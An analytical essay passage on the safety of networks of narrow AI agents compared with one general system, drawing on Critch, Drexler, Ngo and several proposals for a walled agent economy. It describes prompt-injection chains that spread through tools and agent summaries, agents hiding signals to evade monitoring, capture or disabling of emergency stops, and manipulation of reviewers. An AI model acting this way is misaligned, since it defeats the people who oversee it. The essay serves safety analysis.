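The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes a related argument about AI that only advises and leaves people to act. If the software takes one second to decide and a person takes another second to approve the decision, speeding up the software can never make the whole process more than twice as fast. Once the software takes only a hundredth of a second, approval takes up 99% of the total time and is the obvious step to cut. People may also stop being useful for checking decisions. When people and chess programs began playing as teams, the people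 chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes were increasingly losing games.

Gwern compares tools with agents rather than narrow systems with general ones, so the argument doesn't show that narrow agents will become general. A trading program, for example, can act without approval and still only trade. The argument does give a good reason to doubt that human approval will last. Some Claude Code users switch off permission checks, which fits the argument well.

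Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, thinks competition between AI-run companies could continue no matter which companies take part, and is less concerned with what each agent is like. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who leads, anyone who wanders off will catch up, and persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person.

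In Critch's stories, companies automate to keep up with their rivals, and the most automated ones trade increasingly with one another until they no longer need people. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another. In a third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In every version, the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI might not help, because a rival could take over its business.

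Critics object that the AI systems in these stories must already be failing their owners, who need air and water like everyone else. That is a fair objection to the extreme ending, but a board could still give up one check after another to stay competitive without wanting the result. The bank run is a small example of how sensible choices can add up to a disaster. Ten companies that each ran one general system would face the same pressure, so the argument counts against having many competing owners, whether their AI is narrow or general.

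Reid and colleagues also find that the number of owners matters, because an organisation loses access to controls once its agents deal with outsiders. In one of their examples, an attacker slips an update into a popular online tool. The tool still returns the data agents expect, but with hidden instructions added. Some agents obey the instructions, and others pass them on in summaries to agents at partner firms. Within hours the instructions are running at dozens of organisations, including some that had vetted their own agents thoroughly.

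Even so, Ngo thinks a superintelligent system made of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a single agent with open-ended goals. Ngo would still concentrate research on the single agent because its risk is larger. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. Ngo's main doubt about the fleet is whether truly limited agents could stay competitive.

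### Whether agents stay narrow

Drexler expects a service to lack skills that are far from its task, just as a system trained only to recognise images can't prove theorems. Most of today's agents are built differently. Reid and colleagues describe firms that give general-purpose models tightly limited jobs, so a bank's document checker may be narrow only because its permissions are, while the model it runs on can also write software and discuss chemistry.

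A developer also has less reason to cut unneeded skills when it trains one general model and rents it to thousands of customers. A bank that rents the model can't remove its knowledge of chemistry. A small specialised model might be cheaper to run, which could justify training one for a high-volume job. But Hyland and colleagues point out that the usual methods for shrinking models aim to preserve their abilities, not to remove chosen ones. They don't know whether an agent would use other abilities to compensate if developers restricted one, such as planning. Training a model on a narrow task may even cause harmful behaviour on unrelated problems.

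The spread of browser tools that Stein measured suggests that permissions are becoming looser too. Limiting permissions still helps an owner who controls them, but it offers much less assurance about a stranger's agent, because outsiders can't see its permissions and its owner can change them at any time.

### Whether messages stay readable

A network of agents is easier to inspect than a single model only if people, or software they trust, can understand the messages the agents send one another. At present they often can, because agents mostly write in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues also found that when firms link tightly limited agents, the first agent usually passes on the whole original request, sometimes in a fixed format. That leaves little room for misunderstanding.

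Reid and colleagues warn that agents' messages could become unreadable to people over time, and that agents might hide signals in innocent-looking text to evade monitoring. In an open environment, nobody can require agents to remain readable. Hyland and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, that agents with tight limits on communication may develop compact codes people can't follow. This is a difficulty for their own proposal, which relies on limiting agents' resources. An owner could let agents write longer messages, but would then have more text to check.

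Some of Drexler's controls would work even if overseers couldn't read the agents' messages. Overseers could still see which services an agent called, and they could limit what it passed on by restricting the information it was given. Restricting information is a weaker control for agents that run on general models, because those models have already learned a great deal in training.

Readable messages can also be wrong, as Agent C's false revenue figure and the AI Village's invented contact list were. A single general system may write out its reasoning too, and its developer can also probe the model's internal activity. A fleet's messages are therefore an advantage only if its owner requires them to be readable and checks them against outside evidence, such as the previous year's accounts.

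### Whether limited parts keep the whole limited

Hyland and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a chart of abilities, such as planning and coding, that marks a safe limit for each. A general system needs a lot of every ability to handle many kinds of task, so it is likely to exceed at least one limit. Several specialists can complete a task together while the group stays within the limits. But the researchers admit they are assuming that harm requires too much of a single ability. If modest amounts of several abilities are enough to cause harm, a group can be dangerous even when none of its members is.

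Dividing the office assistant's work can fail in this way. Suppose one agent reads web pages, another reads client files and a third sends emails. If the first passes its summaries to the second, and the second passes its answers to the third, an instruction hidden in a web page can travel down the chain and cause the third agent to email out client files. The division protects the files only if something checks what the agents pass to each other. Tomašev and colleagues mention CaMeL, a system in which a separate program enforces rules about where data may go, even after an attacker has fooled the model. A single owner could apply such rules to the whole chain, but if the three agents belong to different companies, each company may control only its own part.

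The orchestrator is harder to limit. Ngo argues that an agent able to combine others for any task would need broad knowledge of the world, excellent planning skills, and a long time to carry out its plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other agents to pursue them. Hyland and colleagues agree that an unrestricted orchestrator would bring back the single powerful system. They propose giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several check one another, and referring safety-critical decisions to people or certified systems. Ngo expected Drexler to give a similar answer, and thought the real disagreement was over how well such divided coordination could compete.

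Dividing a task among agents often increases the total work. With an orchestrator, the small teams described earlier took nearly four times as many reasoning turns as a single agent. Hyland and colleagues accept that one agent may do better when a task depends on a shared context or a long chain of reasoning, while teams suit work that can run in parallel. Planning a large project seems to need a shared context, so competition will probably favour very capable orchestrators. A fleet with such an orchestrator would have most of the problems of a general system as well as those of a fleet.

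Drexler doesn't claim that limiting each service is enough to make the whole system safe. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks interactions between services might produce something that behaves like an agent with harmful goals. A complete set of services would also include the service of building dangerous agents.

### Noticing general ability in a network

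Developers can test a single model before they release it, but a network of agents has no release date, and its abilities can change whenever an agent joins or two agents start working together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly do tasks none of their members can do alone, across a wide enough range to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities.

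Showing that a group of agents has a new ability requires knowing what each agent can do alone. Testing 1,000 agents on 1,000 varied tasks would take a million tests before anyone tests a group. The results would also be hard to interpret when general models do small jobs. An agent may be unable to write a financial report alone only because it has no tool for running code. If it could write the report with that tool, the group's success would reflect how the owner had divided permissions, not a new ability.

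The pattern of connections may offer another clue. Tomašev and colleagues would look for stable groups that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". One simple measure compares the links that a group of n agents uses with the number it could use:

**density = links in use / (n(n − 1)/2)**

Ten agents have 45 possible links, so a group that uses 40 of them has a density of 0.89. That group stands out in a network of a million agents with ten links each, where the overall density is about 0.00001. But the agents in a company's payroll department might be just as closely linked. And a group made up of an orchestrator and nine helpers that never contact one another has only nine links, for a density of 0.2, but could be far more capable.

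False alarms would be a problem here, as they are in monitoring single actions. If only one of 100,000 groups were dangerous, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest paying most attention to sudden jumps in problem-solving that coincide with growing resources and closer coordination. Combining these signs should reduce false alarms but could miss slow growth, so they also suggest tracking trends.

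A group's members may change constantly, because owners delete, restart and copy agents, and agents create helpers. A map of the network would soon be out of date, as a map of Meta's services would. When agents have many owners, probably no one would have the whole map.

Detection could build on laboratory research by Riedl, described by Reid and colleagues, in which agents prompted to think about what other agents might do organised themselves into goal-directed groups with stable roles that nobody had assigned. But Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for applying such measures in open environments "does not currently exist". Researchers would also struggle to find out how often a detector missed real cases, because patchwork AGI is still hypothetical. They could build test networks with a hidden group ability, but planted failures proved easier to trace than real ones, so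 planted abilities might be easier to find too.

A single owner is in a better position to oversee its agents. A bank, for example, could record which of its agents call which others, and regularly test the most closely linked groups on tasks outside their normal work.

### A walled-off economy in four layers

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents work in an economy separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with a few guarded connections. It would have four layers of protection:

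| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit what agents can do to one another and to the outside world | Guarded connections, verified identities, fees for harm, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to attacks, a reliable way to stop each agent, individual sandboxes |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules did not prevent | Risk tracking, independent human overseers, deliberate test attacks |
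| Regulation | Give outside authorities power over the economy | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

The economy would have internal walls to slow a sudden growth in ability. An agent in the area for running code could contact one in the area for data only through a monitored gateway. Automatic rules would isolate agents and limit their resources if they suddenly did much better on tests, took over a large share of the computing or created new agents very quickly. In an emergency, the operator could disable risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves. To stop an agent completely, the operator would also have to find and stop every job it had passed to others.

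Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the design depends on the layers failing in different ways, and say that many of its measures still need to be developed. As with paired monitors, four layers would add much less protection if the agents, monitors and AI judges all ran on similar models.

### Leaks and capture

A completely sealed agent economy would be of little use, because agents are valuable for what they do for people outside it. Any channel that carries useful work could also carry harm, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. They want people to check agents' outputs before those outputs affect the real world, but admit that a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them too much to check.

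Limiting an agent to giving advice may not contain its effects. Gwern points out that a navigation app only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow it that it changes the traffic. Similarly, agents that only wrote investment reports could move share prices.

Agents also already have connections that the wall would have to cut or guard. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases, and Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses and comparing several designs, which seems much more realistic than enclosing a whole economy at once.

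Whoever runs the gateways, the identity register and the emergency stop has power over every agent inside. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable it, bypass it or use it as a weapon. For example, a company that controlled the register could expel its rivals' agents. The proposal also hides some of the limits that trigger intervention, so that agents can't stay just below them, but that would make it hard for outsiders to check whether the operator applies the limits fairly.

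Dividing control of shared infrastructure among many bodies would make it harder for one company to take over, but agents might still capture it. Reid and colleagues describe how agents could praise one another in a reputation system, or fill a directory with tools that favour their owners. Agents already build some of this infrastructure. Among servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. People may have asked for these tools, so the rise doesn't show capture, but it does show that agents could come to shape much of their own environment.

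A single general system is vulnerable to capture too, because whoever controls its developer controls the system. Hyland and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer many limited agents with separate owners. But the fleet loses much of that advantage if all its agents depend on one register and one emergency stop.
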